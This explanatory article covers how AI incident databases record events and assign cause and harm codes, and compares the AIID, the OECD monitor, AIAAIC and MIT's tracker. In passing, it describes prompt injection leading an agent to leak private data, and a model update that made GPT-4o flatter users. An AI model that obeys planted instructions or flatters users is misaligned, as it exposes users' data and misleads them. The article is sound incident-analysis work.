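# How AI incident databases are structured: event records versus coded causes of failure

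## What an incident record says and what a cause code adds

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, which opened publicly in late 2020, is one of the best known. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the post that announced it, says it was modelled on the aviation industry's incident records and on the numbered catalogue of software flaws that security engineers use. The reasoning was that developers who can look up past failures are less likely to repeat them. The post attributes an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents.

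When an aircraft catches fire, investigators work out why, and the law has long required the aviation industry to report incidents together with such findings. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that AI has no equivalent tradition. People who study AI failures therefore mostly have to start from what the press and the courts have made public. As a result, most entries in AI databases record only what happened, when, to whom and with which system. A smaller body of work adds a judgement about what made the system fail.

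### Reports, incidents, near misses and hazards

A *report* is one published account of an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a company statement. An *incident* is the event itself, and an *event record* is the database entry that describes it. One incident may have dozens of reports. In Incident 72 of the AI Incident Database, for example, police arrested a social-media user after machine translation turned the user's "good morning" post into "attack them". Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the rulebook for that database's editors: "A report is evidence; an incident ID is an editorial synthesis." More news coverage of the arrest, or a later lawsuit over it, would therefore add reports to Incident 72 without creating a new incident.

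The editors fill in a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. They use the word "alleged" because they record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. The description covers how AI was involved in the event, but the form has no separate field for why the system behaved as it did.

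*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for AI agents, defines a *near miss* as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor use a narrower term, *near harm*, which requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

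A *hazard* is a circumstance that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The AI Incident Database calls these "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that small alterations to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Databases draw the line between hazards and incidents differently, so the same near miss can be a hazard in one and an incident in another. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which contains the definitions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for its own monitor, classifies near misses as hazards.

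Perset and Aranda also locate hazards in the design, training and operating context of an AI system. On that view, many hazards are causes that have not yet had their effect.

### The chain from cause to harm

It helps to lay a failure out as a chain with four links:

cause → system behaviour → event → harm

The cause is a fact about how people designed, trained or set up the system. It leads the system to behave in a certain way, such as producing a false translation. The behaviour becomes an event when it has an effect outside the system, for example when a police officer acts on the translation. The harm is what somebody suffers as a result.

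An event record covers what happened, who was harmed, and as much of the system's behaviour as outsiders could see. A *harm code* classifies the kind or severity of the consequence, and a *cause code* classifies why the incident occurred. For the mistranslated greeting, a harm code would record the loss of liberty, while a cause code would name whatever made the software get the phrase wrong, such as too little training text in the user's language. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides existing taxonomies (defined sets of categories, with rules for applying them) into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm it did. One widely used set of harm categories comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* defines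 AI harm as harm, or potential for harm, that an entity experiences and that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

Some labels that look like causes describe behaviour that itself has causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a bank account. They include "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a user's request, among the factors behind an incident. They add that these errors, though closest to the incident, arise from how developers built the system and the circumstances in which it ran. An engineer who reads "the model misunderstood the request" therefore still has to find out what caused the misunderstanding to prevent a repeat.

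### One event with three possible causes

In an invented case, a customer asks a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot whether she can return a sofa she bought two months ago, and the chatbot promises her a full refund. The retailer accepts returns for only thirty days and refuses to pay. She goes to a newspaper, and an incident database records the story. The event record gives the date, the retailer as deployer, the customer as the harmed party, the chatbot as the system involved, and a sentence or two about the broken promise. The harm code is financial loss.

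The cause may have been a *design choice*, a decision about what a system should do and how its parts fit together. For example, the retailer's engineers may have let the chatbot answer questions about returns from the language model's general knowledge, without a way to look up the company's own terms. Many shops take furniture back after two months, so the model would have produced a plausible answer that was wrong for this shop. The fix would be to redesign the service so that the chatbot either retrieves the current policy and answers from it or hands refund questions to staff.

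Or suppose the chatbot did retrieve the correct policy text, but the model's supplier had tuned it on customer ratings. Customers rate a yes more highly than a no, so the model acquired a tendency to agree. This tendency is a *training artefact*, a property that a model acquires from its training data, objective or procedure. Ezell and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which users reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The supplier has to change the feedback and retrain the model, and until then every other business that uses the model is exposed to the same fault.

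The last possibility is that the design and the model were sound, but an employee had written a Christmas offer of ninety-day returns into the system prompt and nobody removed it in January. The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation. It is part of the *deployment configuration*, the settings around a trained model in use, along with its tools, permissions and monitoring. Someone can delete the line in a minute, but a more lasting remedy is a rule that whoever changes the returns policy also checks the prompt.

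The event record is identical in all three versions. It doesn't show whether the retailer's engineers, the model's supplier or the person who maintains the prompt needs to act. If the supplier retrains the model when the fault is a Christmas offer left in the prompt, the next customer will get the same promise. Another retailer with a similar chatbot also can't tell from the record whether to worry. That retailer should worry if the fault lies in a model both companies use, but probably not if it was a line left in the first retailer's prompt.

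The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Ezell and colleagues group system prompts with training data because both stay the same between uses of the agent. They concede that some factors fit more than one category, and recommend choosing the one that best helps an analyst find a remedy. That seems the right test, since the main reason to code causes is to find remedies.

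### Several causes at once, and what the word claims

The three versions of the chatbot story can also overlap. Perhaps the old offer was in the prompt and the engineers had built no check of the chatbot's answers against the written policy. If either problem had been absent, the customer would have received no false promise, so both are causes, and each has its own fix. Ezell and colleagues describe a real type of failure with this structure, called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent treats as an instruction. An agent that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page has failed partly because of the page and partly because its developers filtered its inputs poorly. The operator can block the page and the developers can improve the filter. Causes can also combine in ways that nobody foresaw. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter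 its users, the company wrote that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, might together have led to the flattery.

Because an incident can have more than one cause, the shares of incidents with each cause need not add up to 100 percent. Pittaras and McGregor attached technical labels to 41 incidents and found an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident. Their annotators gave every label a confidence modifier, either "known" or "potential", and about half of all the labels were "potential". The average therefore probably reflects both incidents that had several causes and annotators who could not narrow down the possible causes.

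Calling something a cause also means claiming that the event would not have happened without it. Atherton and McGregor use a test of this kind, the "but-for" test from law, to decide whether an event belongs in the database. An editor considers whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The refund case is easy to decide from a newspaper story alone, because there would have been no promise without the chatbot.

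A cause code applies the same test to one part of the system, and the newspaper is of little help there. The retailer could run the test by deleting the Christmas offer, putting the customer's question to the chatbot a hundred times, and comparing the number of false promises with the number it gets when the offer is present. If deleting the offer reduces them from ninety to five, the offer very probably caused the promise to this customer, although language models vary their answers and no rerun can settle what happened in a single conversation. The test can mislead if the old offer and the model's tendency to agree would each have been enough to produce the promise. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both as causes. The retailer would have to remove them together to find out.

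Outsiders can rarely run such tests. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Companies seldom make these public. Pittaras and McGregor accept that people outside a company seldom know the exact causes of an incident, and they present their own labels as expert inference. A cause code based on press coverage is best read as a hypothesis about the case.

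### Separating the record from its classification

Computer security numbers individual flaws separately from the types of mistake behind them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), founded in 1999, has one numbered record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists more than 900 types of mistake that can make software or hardware vulnerable, such as missing authentication. Thousands of flaws can share a CWE number, so a software company can see when it keeps making the same mistake.

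NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how the US National Vulnerability Database takes in CVE records once they are public and classifies the flaws afterwards. Its staff read the public material they can find about each flaw within their scope, then assign a CWE category. They can revise that category later without giving the flaw a new identifier.

Even in software security, causes are recorded less well than events. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, notes in its *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* (last revised in March 2024) that vulnerability descriptions often give the result of an attack ("gain privileges", "execute malicious code") and leave out the error that made it possible. It also acknowledges that the industry does not yet match vulnerabilities to their underlying weaknesses accurately at scale. Security analysts have had decades of practice and can often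 inspect the faulty code, so identifying causes is unlikely to be easier for those who maintain AI incident databases.

The parallel is also imperfect because a CVE record describes a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. McGregor and colleagues accordingly compare vulnerabilities with AI issues, not AI incidents. Separating records from labels is still useful for incidents, because several groups can then classify the same events by different schemes and argue over the results without changing the list of events. The AI Incident Database works this way. Its *List of taxonomies* offers CSET's harm codes, Pittaras and McGregor's scheme of Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), and a set of risk labels from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and leaves responsibility for each scheme with that scheme's contributors. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these schemes covers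 the whole database.

Other collections differ in who applies the labels and what the labels describe. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort news stories and write the entries each day. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that applies a language model to 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* describes an independent collection, begun in 2019, that covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares these four with its own catalogue of 487 agent-related records, which requires fields for the mechanism of failure.

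| Database | One entry | Who labels it | Main labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event and its reports | Editors and outside contributors | Parties and systems; optional harm and cause codes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | A cluster of news articles | Language models | Harm, severity, people affected, country |
| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or controversy | Human curators | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
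| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | A language model | Risk, harm severity, and who or what acted, with what intent and when |
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed agent failure or demonstrated weakness | A curator, then a second reviewer | Mechanism, agent's role, safeguards, outcome |

### Measuring agreement between coders

Since a cause code is a judgement, two people may read the same record and choose different codes. The obvious measure of coder agreement is the share of records on which they choose the same one. But this makes any rarely used label look reliable, because two coders who almost never apply it will agree most of the time by default. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

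kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide whether the deployment configuration was a cause in each of 100 incidents. Each answers yes 20 times and no 80 times. They agree on 84 incidents, 12 of them yes and 72 no, so observed agreement is 0.84. If each had assigned the same number of yes and no answers at random, both would have said yes to a given incident with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and no with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give, so 84 percent agreement is halfway between the two in this case. The raw counts also show this limited agreement, since both coders said yes to only 12 of the 28 incidents where at least one did.

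An agreement figure is meaningful only if the coders worked independently. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 of their records, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no agreement figure. Even independent coders can agree and both be wrong. Two people who read the same newspaper story about the sofa might both blame the model's training when the Christmas offer was actually in the prompt.

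## How event databases turn reports into records

The newspaper story about the sofa could reach the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a public form on its website. The people who submit the most reports are current or former editors of the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI harms. The study used a March 2025 copy of the database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58.

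### From submission to record

The submitter enters the article's web address, headline, author, publication date and full text. Atherton and McGregor treat this step as preserving evidence, so editors may remove menus and adverts but must not paraphrase the story. The submitter also marks the report as an incident or an issue, and either enters the number of an existing incident or leaves that box empty to propose a new one.

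An editor then checks that the story describes a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or near harm, and that at least one source supports the essentials. The sofa story qualifies because the customer lost money. If the chatbot had made the same promise to someone who never relied on it, editors would usually treat it as an issue or a product error. Similarly, an invented legal citation is an incident if it reaches a court, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. Service outages don't qualify, however many users complain, unless they do serious damage, such as interrupting emergency care.

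Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event by company, product, place and distinctive phrases. The editor adds later lawsuits to the existing incident, as with the mistranslated greeting, and does the same with official responses. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. When a regulator later investigates, its notice counts as a further report on the incident or a response to it.

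If the event is new, the editor fills in the incident's own fields, and many of the rules for this deal with missing information. The incident date should be the day of the event, which for the sofa is the day of the conversation. If no source gives that day, the editor uses the day harm first occurred, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and, as a last resort, the article's publication date. If the newspaper doesn't name the company behind the chatbot's language model, the editor must not guess it from market share, but can enter a class such as "chatbot developers". Editors also add classes alongside known names, such as "automated driving system developers" alongside Waymo, so that researchers can find comparable incidents at other companies.

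### Issues and variants

The AIID's editors created the "issue" category because, two years after the launch, their review queue had filled up with submissions that described a risk but no harm. McGregor and colleagues mention a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone, and an article about deepfakes in online relationships that had no specific victim. Users can now search such reports alongside incidents. An issue can later lead to an incident, for example if attackers use a reported security flaw to break into someone's account.

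A *variant* is a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. If the retailer's chatbot promised a refund to a second customer, that could be a variant of the first case. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term in November 2022. The following month, they wrote that they expected generative models to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically. They also hoped that collections of variants would become test data, because each variant would preserve another input that had made a system fail.

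Under this definition, an editor can call the second refund a variant only after judging that it had a similar cause to the first. This is hard to judge because the record has no field for causes and the newspaper may not report one. If the first false promise came from a Christmas offer left in the prompt and the second from the model's tendency to agree, they aren't variants. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link when the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, but warn that this link doesn't prove a shared cause. They also let editors open a new incident for a repeated failure if recording it as a variant would hide differences in the people, places or consequences involved.

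### Why incident numbers are not a count

In September 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1697. The highest number can exceed the number of separate incidents because editors can retire a duplicate record's number and redirect it to the other record. They may also give a disinformation campaign one number and a notable episode within it another, so some of the same harm appears twice. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 1,505 records in a snapshot from 17 June 2026.

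Incident numbers don't follow the order of events either. Incident 1690 was among the newest entries in September 2026, but it concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest made the local news in October 2022. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 incident numbers, including twelve in a row about Kosovo (1513 to 1524). Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search local coverage and work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The number of incidents added each month partly reflects how the editors spent their time.

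A company's total can change for similar reasons. If editors merge two tags for the same company, its total can rise even though no new incident has occurred.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of what the AIID's editors do by hand. It gets news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day carry tags related to AI. As the OECD describes the process, a small language model (GPT-4o mini) reads a summary of each event and discards any that look unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model (GPT-4o) then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

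The same two models also classify each article, and the event takes the articles' most common label. An event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Another model, o3-mini, then writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. The software gives it three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.

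Last, the software looks for duplicates. It turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the ten existing entries closest to the new one. It then uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If the sofa customer sued six months after the first story, the AIID would add the lawsuit to the existing incident, but the OECD monitor would probably create a second entry. Long legal disputes can therefore inflate the OECD monitor's totals. The OECD also gives inconsistent figures for the monitor's daily output, with about 10 incidents and hazards in one passage and 30 in another.

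The OECD and the AIID also define incidents differently. For the OECD, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it a hazard, whereas the AIID may record it as a near-harm incident.

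### The AIAAIC Repository and the sizes compared

Curators compile the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository by hand from media, legal, research and other reports. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, put the number of underlying reports at more than 10,000. They also found the repository increasingly hard to manage with its old categories, so a group of volunteers designed new harm labels.

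The AIAAIC repository holds both issues and incidents, and Abercrombie and colleagues included both in the total of more than 1,500 they gave in 2024. Wang and colleagues counted 2,249 AIAAIC records in June 2026, on the same day they counted the AIID's records. The table's two daily figures for the OECD monitor come from the OECD's own description.

| Database | What qualifies | How reports become one entry | Size in June 2026, or growth |
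|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Editors match each report to an event, with no time limit | 1,505 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Software groups articles from about four days of coverage | About 10 or 30 new incidents and hazards a day |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Curators summarise a case and link to reports about it | 2,249 entries, including issues |

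The OECD monitor grows much faster than the AIID. Even at 10 entries a day, it would add about 920 in three months, whereas the AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. Part of the gap exists because the OECD also counts hazards. Some of the rest is probably broader coverage, since software can read far more news than a few editors can, and some probably comes from follow-up stories that became separate entries.

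Neither of the two hand-curated databases, AIAAIC and the AIID, appears to contain most of the other's incidents. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID. Of these 30 different incidents, only six were in both databases, though this is a small sample on one subject.

### Events that do not fit the form

Editors still have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes the kinds that editors found most difficult.

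Some events have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the decision process, and hard to say when the harm ended, because families fell into severe financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the scandal, Incident 101, although each family's experience could count as a separate incident. Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to record because they run for years and change over time. Editors gave a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own record because it had enough coverage, but they recorded other Russian campaigns as whole operations.

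Other failures recur. Several AIID records concern Tesla cars with the same driving software, and the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another. One record describes a car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Another, Incident 711, covers a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Each record counts as one incident in the total. Paeth and colleagues point out that failures repeat even more easily with translation software and chatbots, because a small error rate among millions of users can affect thousands of people.

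Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that records of harm to society as a whole are the hardest to compare. Incident 348, for example, concerns the claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the result. Even if the recommendations damaged public debate, it is difficult to identify a particular viewer they harmed. Paeth and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database chose to index such cases as incidents. The 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor is stricter, and classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. A new study like the one behind Incident 348 might therefore not be recorded as an incident today.

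### One error, counted five ways

In Incident 1695, an AI tool that writes up medical appointments reportedly added to an Australian patient's record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a similar tool writes two million notes a year and inserts a false claim of drug use into one in every thousand, or 2,000 notes. Doctors spot 1,850 of these before anyone relies on them. The other 150 each cause a patient to lose something, such as a prescription or an insurance policy. Newspapers report 12 of these 150, in four waves of coverage several weeks apart.

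| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Every false note | 2,000 |
| Every harmed patient | 150 |
| Every separately reported case | 12 |
| Every wave of news coverage | 4 |
| One incident for the fault, with the other cases as variants | 1, plus 11 variants |

Under the AIID's rules, an editor could record either 12 incidents or one incident with 11 variants, depending on whether the editor thinks the individual cases deserve their own records. The OECD's software would probably create about four entries.

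If the supplier halves the error rate, the number of false notes falls to 1,000, and the number of harmed patients should fall to about 75. But a database with one record for the fault still has one record, and the number of newspaper stories may rise if the subject has become popular. The counting rule also affects research on causes. If a researcher codes the cause of every incident, this fault counts as 12 cases under one rule and one case under another, which could change which cause looks most common.

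Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The model found two matching records for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The number of records thus rose sixfold, while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold. Six of the 12 records described individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated harm must come from the remaining three. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about the number of users affected.

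### Matching new reports automatically

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help editors find the incident a new report belongs to. They took 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 snapshot of AIID, leaving out issues. Their system joins the title and description of each text, converts them into an embedding, and ranks all incidents by similarity to the report. They trained the models on three quarters of the data, used an eighth to tune them, and tested them on the remaining 475 reports.

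The best model placed the correct incident among its first three suggestions for 98.2 percent of the test reports, compared with 58.4 percent for BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared keywords. The best model's figure fell to 77.2 percent when it had only titles, without descriptions. The researchers also calculated a score that gives one point for a correct first suggestion, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. The best model averaged 0.963, which implies that its first suggestion was right about 95 percent of the time.

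These results are impressive, but the test was easier than an editor's job. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the system never had to recognise a new event. It always ranks the existing incidents, even when none of them matches. An editor would need a similarity score below which to open a new record, and the researchers didn't test one. A good cutoff could be hard to find, because reports of two robotaxi collisions in the same city may be almost identical.

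The test may also overstate how well the trained models perform. The 475 reports are an eighth of all the reports, which suggests that the researchers split the data by report rather than by incident. If so, the training set would often have included other articles about the same incident. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the system in the AIID's workflow. On this evidence, it would be useful for giving editors a shortlist, but they would still have to decide whether a report describes a recorded event or a new one.

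### What "alleged" permits

Editors can fill in most event fields from the news because people outside the company can observe what those fields describe. The sofa customer knows what the chatbot promised, when it did so and how much she lost. A court filing includes a date and the parties' names, and journalists collect such details anyway.

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm can be alleged, editors can record a claim from a lawsuit before any court has ruled on it. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the database advises contributors to document a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that one occurred.

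Atherton and McGregor ask editors to choose wording that reflects the state of the evidence. Editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title while a claim is in dispute, and drop the qualifier once a court or regulator has formally found a violation. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the claim remains alleged. Editors can't use these qualifiers to introduce their own guesses. A deepfake detector's output may not be enough for them to state as fact that a video is AI-generated. If later reporting undermines the evidence that AI was involved, they may have to remove the incident.

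The OECD's definition requires actual harm and has no such qualifier. However, the OECD doesn't independently verify the articles in its monitor, so its models can only detect whether the press describes actual harm. Its incidents therefore also depend on what sources claim.

Causes seldom enter the record this way, because few sources allege them. The customer can allege that the chatbot promised her a refund, but she never saw the prompt, so she can't allege that someone left a Christmas offer in it.

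## Labels for harm, and "causal" labels that say only who and when

Researchers who want more detail than the AIID's editors record can add their own labels to its incidents. Two of the largest efforts came from CSET, whose coders classified harms by hand, and from MIT, whose tracker uses a language model. MIT calls three of its labels causal, but they record who acted, whether intentionally, and when, so an engineer could not use them to decide what to repair.

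### Why the AIID hosts several taxonomies

When the AIID published its first taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that reasonable people would have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. The database therefore accepts several taxonomies and treats none as the correct one.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) later set conditions for new taxonomies. Contributors should have expertise in the subject, explain how they developed their categories, and define them clearly enough to settle disputes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, prefers taxonomies that contributors have already applied to every incident they fit and will keep applying to new ones, but it requires neither. A taxonomy on the site may therefore cover only part of the database.

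The policy also calls for categories that describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". A cause code can meet this condition by naming a component, such as an outdated system prompt, instead of a company. But readers can often work out who maintained that component, so cause codes are harder to keep neutral than dates or places.

### CSET's harm labels

CSET's first version did include a field for causes. Georgetown students applied it in 2021 to all the incidents then in the database, choosing from three types of failure. "Specification" meant that the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator wanted. "Robustness" meant that the system acted unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. "Assurance" meant that people couldn't adequately monitor or control the system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under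 robustness, 16 under assurance and 22 as unknown or unclear. The counts total 118 for 100 incidents because coders could choose more than one answer.

The categories are too broad to identify what needs fixing. The furniture retailer never wanted its chatbot to promise refunds after two months, so the sofa case would be a specification failure whether the cause was the missing policy lookup, the supplier's tuning or the Christmas offer in the prompt.

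CSET dropped this field from its second version. Coders instead answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether they could clearly link the technology to the harm, which is close to a but-for test for the system as a whole. In another field, they recorded the system's technical methods, such as neural networks or decision trees. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, CSET expected coders to lack the information for this field and told them to enter "unclear" in that case.

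Most of the second version concerns harm, which CSET divides into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm includes discrimination, violations of rights and the spread of misinformation. CSET separates the two because people agree more readily about tangible harm, and its coders disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one example CSET gives, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee or the fans.

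For tangible harm, coders also recorded whether the case was harm that had occurred, a near miss, or a hazard, which CSET calls a "harm issue". A self-driving car running a red light is a near miss if a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second and a harm issue if the junction is empty. CSET didn't ask coders to do this for intangible harm because the reports often gave too little detail.

Two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and CSET made random quality checks before publication. The annotators could decide that an AIID incident didn't meet CSET's own definition of AI harm. In 2017, an AI-powered metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff hadn't applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The AIID includes the crash, but CSET doesn't count it as AI harm because the train's AI didn't cause it. The AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*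 list 43 incidents in which treatment differed by race, of which 37 met CSET's definition.

CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The AIID has roughly doubled since then, so most of its incidents have no CSET labels.

### From types of harm to mechanisms

CSET returned to the question of how harm comes about in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which drew six mechanisms from more than 200 of the coded incidents. Three involve intent to harm: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses an ordinary one, or an attacker compromises it. The other three are unintentional. The AI may fail, the people supervising it may miss its errors, or a working system may be wrong for its setting. Hoffmann's example of a system wrong for its setting is Starbucks scheduling software that matched staff to expected customer numbers and left workers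 with unpredictable hours and incomes.

Hoffmann then tested the six categories on a random sample of 200 AIID incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one, because the reports didn't identify the underlying model.

These mechanisms are more useful than harm codes for preventing incidents. A company whose staff keep approving bad recommendations needs a different remedy from one whose model makes too many mistakes. But "AI failure" covers every error, malfunction, biased output and decline in performance, so all three versions of the sofa case would fall under it.

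### How the MIT tracker labels an incident

MIT's researchers developed their taxonomies for the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from many sources. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and 23 subdomains. The causal taxonomy has three labels, which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines as follows:

- *Entity* is whoever or whatever a source presents as the main cause of the risk: an AI, a human or something else.
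- *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which MIT takes to mean use by end users.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker applies these labels to the AIID. The software sends each incident's reports to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in the original version. The model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns the domain and causal labels. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the news reports had led it to misjudge severity.

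The model also writes a short justification for each label, which researchers can check if they doubt the label. The tool rates whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification. In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20 percent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

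The severity scale began with ten types of harm based on CSET's taxonomy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now covers 13 types, including psychological harm, and each is rated on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Incidents with no reported harm of a given type are also rated "negligible", so a negligible rating doesn't necessarily mean that minor harm occurred.

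### The labels applied to a known cause

Hoffmann describes a case in which the cause eventually became public. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under a Medicaid programme. It cut many people's hours drastically even though their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced an inspection, which found that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. This led to wrong calculations for more than 19 percent of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the software vendor had found the errors, despite continuing complaints.

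The table applies the published definitions to this case by hand.

| Label | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: access to public services affected | Yes | People lost hours of home care |
| CSET: technology clearly linked to the harm | Yes | The algorithm set the hours |
| MIT: risk subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | The algorithm calculated needs wrongly |
| MIT: entity | AI | The decision came from the software |
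| MIT: intent | Unintentional | The wrong calculations were not an expected result |
| MIT: timing | Post-deployment | People lost care once the state used the software |

A coder could have chosen all six answers before the lawsuit, when nobody knew about the errors. The answers would also be the same if the agency had entered a wrong setting, or if the vendor had trained a model on unrepresentative patients. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether the cause was a design choice, a deployment configuration or a training artefact.

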